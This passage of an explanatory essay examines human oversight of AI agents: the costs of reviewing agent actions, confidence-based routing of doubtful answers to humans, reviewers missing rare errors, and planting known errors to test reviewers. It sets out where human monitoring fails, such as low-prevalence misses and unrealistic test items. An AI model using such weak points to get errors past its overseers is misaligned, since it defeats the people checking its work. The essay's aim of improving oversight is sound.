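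It is hard to tell how many errors the company missed by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. After an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature, once the researchers allowed for authors' workloads. The lost human reviews may have been catching little, or the AI reviewers may have made up for them. But both measures depend on someone noticing the errors, so unnoticed errors could also explain these results. The company was also unusually keen on AI and gave its engineers unlimited tools, and the change was not randomised.

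### Reading only the doubtful actions

Reviewers need less time if they can concentrate on the actions most likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems can identify these themselves. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, gave 16 systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a human. The researchers set this level using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

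The cost per case is the agent's cost plus the share of cases reviewed times the cost of a review. Two equally accurate systems can therefore cost very different amounts to oversee. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach a target of 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, or 960 fewer in every 10,000. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

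Other systems varied even more. To meet the target, humans had to review 21.3% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 67.7% for Kimi-K2.7-Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and no cut-off between them met the target, so a human had to review every case. A target of 85% would have required humans to review more than 90% of cases for every system.

These shares assume that human reviewers get 90% of cases right, which Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. GPT-5.4 would miss the target if reviewers were right less than about 80% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they were right less than about 68% of the time. The extra review also raised accuracy by different amounts, because the researchers chose cautious cut-offs. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, estimated accuracy was 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5.

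The 30% of cases that Sonnet 5 would send to a reviewer contained roughly 58% of its errors, calculated from the published figures. If the invented company's agents ranked their actions by certainty equally well, it could use the detailed log for the 3,000 least certain actions and the ordinary log for the rest. Reviewers would catch about nine extra errors instead of 15, but each would cost about $170 instead of $256 with the quick log. With the slow log, the cost would fall from $922 to about $520, which is less than the bonus.

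The saving may be smaller in practice. Sonnet 5 was wrong on more than a quarter of the hospital questions, whereas the invented agents are wrong once in a hundred actions. A very accurate agent may be confident about the few mistakes it makes.

### How often people miss rare errors

The assumed catch rate, 40 of the 100 errors, is close to the 39% of silent defects that programmers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. But a third of the programs in that experiment had a silent defect, and psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

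*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Errors at the invented company are as rare as targets in the second condition, though spotting an object in an image is different from finding a mistake in a log.

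People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to say a target is there. Their ability to tell targets from other things changes much less, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Earlier studies found the same pattern in radiologists and airport security officers, so experience doesn't seem to prevent it.

A better log makes an error easier to see, but it may not make reviewers more willing to object. A bonus might, because it gives them more reason to flag something they are unsure about. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but that target frequency had a stronger effect.

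Feedback can make the problem worse. In several studies that Caruso and colleagues review, people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each item whether they had been right. The feedback was nearly always that there had been nothing to find. Feedback helped the programmers in the earlier experiment, but two thirds of their agent's first attempts were defective, so they would have learned from it to expect mistakes.

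The log also limits how many errors a reader can catch. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. It judged that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. If the 72% figure also applied to the invented company, a reader who relied only on the log could catch at most about 72 of the 100 errors. The 55 in the example would be about three quarters of that. The real limit could be lower, because evidence is easier to recognise when the reader already knows the run failed.

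### Test items with known answers

Airports can measure how often security officers miss rare threats. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the officer reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport detected 88% of these threats. If an officer's detection rate is too low, EU rules at many airports require the officer to retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

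The airports use the results to decide who must retrain, but an employer could also base bonuses on them. The employer already knows the correct answer for each item, so nobody has to audit it, and misses are as easy to count as catches. To discourage reviewers from flagging everything, the employer could also include harmless items that look suspicious.

Suppose the invented company replaces its audits with 100 planted errors a week. Each takes ten minutes to write and one minute to review, so together they cost about $730. If reviewers catch half of them and earn $50 for each, the bonuses come to $2,500. If they also catch ten more real errors, as in the original example, each extra real error caught costs about $320 instead of $583. Easier planted errors would cost more overall, because reviewers who caught 88% of them would earn $4,400 in bonuses. That would raise the cost of each extra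 real error caught to more than $500, without necessarily helping reviewers find any more of them.

The company should probably pay by the month, because a reviewer's weekly score depends too much on chance. About four full-time reviewers could handle 10,000 actions a week at a minute per action, so each would see about 25 planted errors a week. A reviewer who catches half of them on average could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70% in a given week.

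Planted items may improve detection even without a bonus. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. They then added either displays known to contain a T or a mixed block of displays, with feedback on each added display. Both methods helped the students find more of the real targets, and false alarms remained rare. A later experiment suggested that the added targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

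The students also took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no target. At a minute per action, a similar slowdown would cost the company about $570 a week. The students who saw only added targets saw them far more often than the company's reviewers would see planted errors. A quarter of their displays contained a T, whereas 100 planted errors would raise the company's error rate only from 1% to about 2%. Reaching 25% would take 3,200 planted errors a week.

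The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people check each scan. But paying a second person is expensive, so test items could still be useful to an employer who can't afford one.

Test items also have to look like real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues had officers rate a sample of the airport's test images, and the officers judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons, so high scores on test images may be a poor measure of how well officers detect real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but these come from a different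 kind of test and can't be compared directly with the 88% detection rate.

When Becker and colleagues had students look for two different letters, the added displays helped most with the letter that appeared in them more often. This makes it more plausible that supervisors would only learn to pass the test, as Mitchell and colleagues worry.

The company could reduce both problems by reusing mistakes its own agents have made. These would look realistic and cost less to prepare. But the company could reuse only errors that somebody had caught, so reviewers would get no practice with the kinds that everyone misses.
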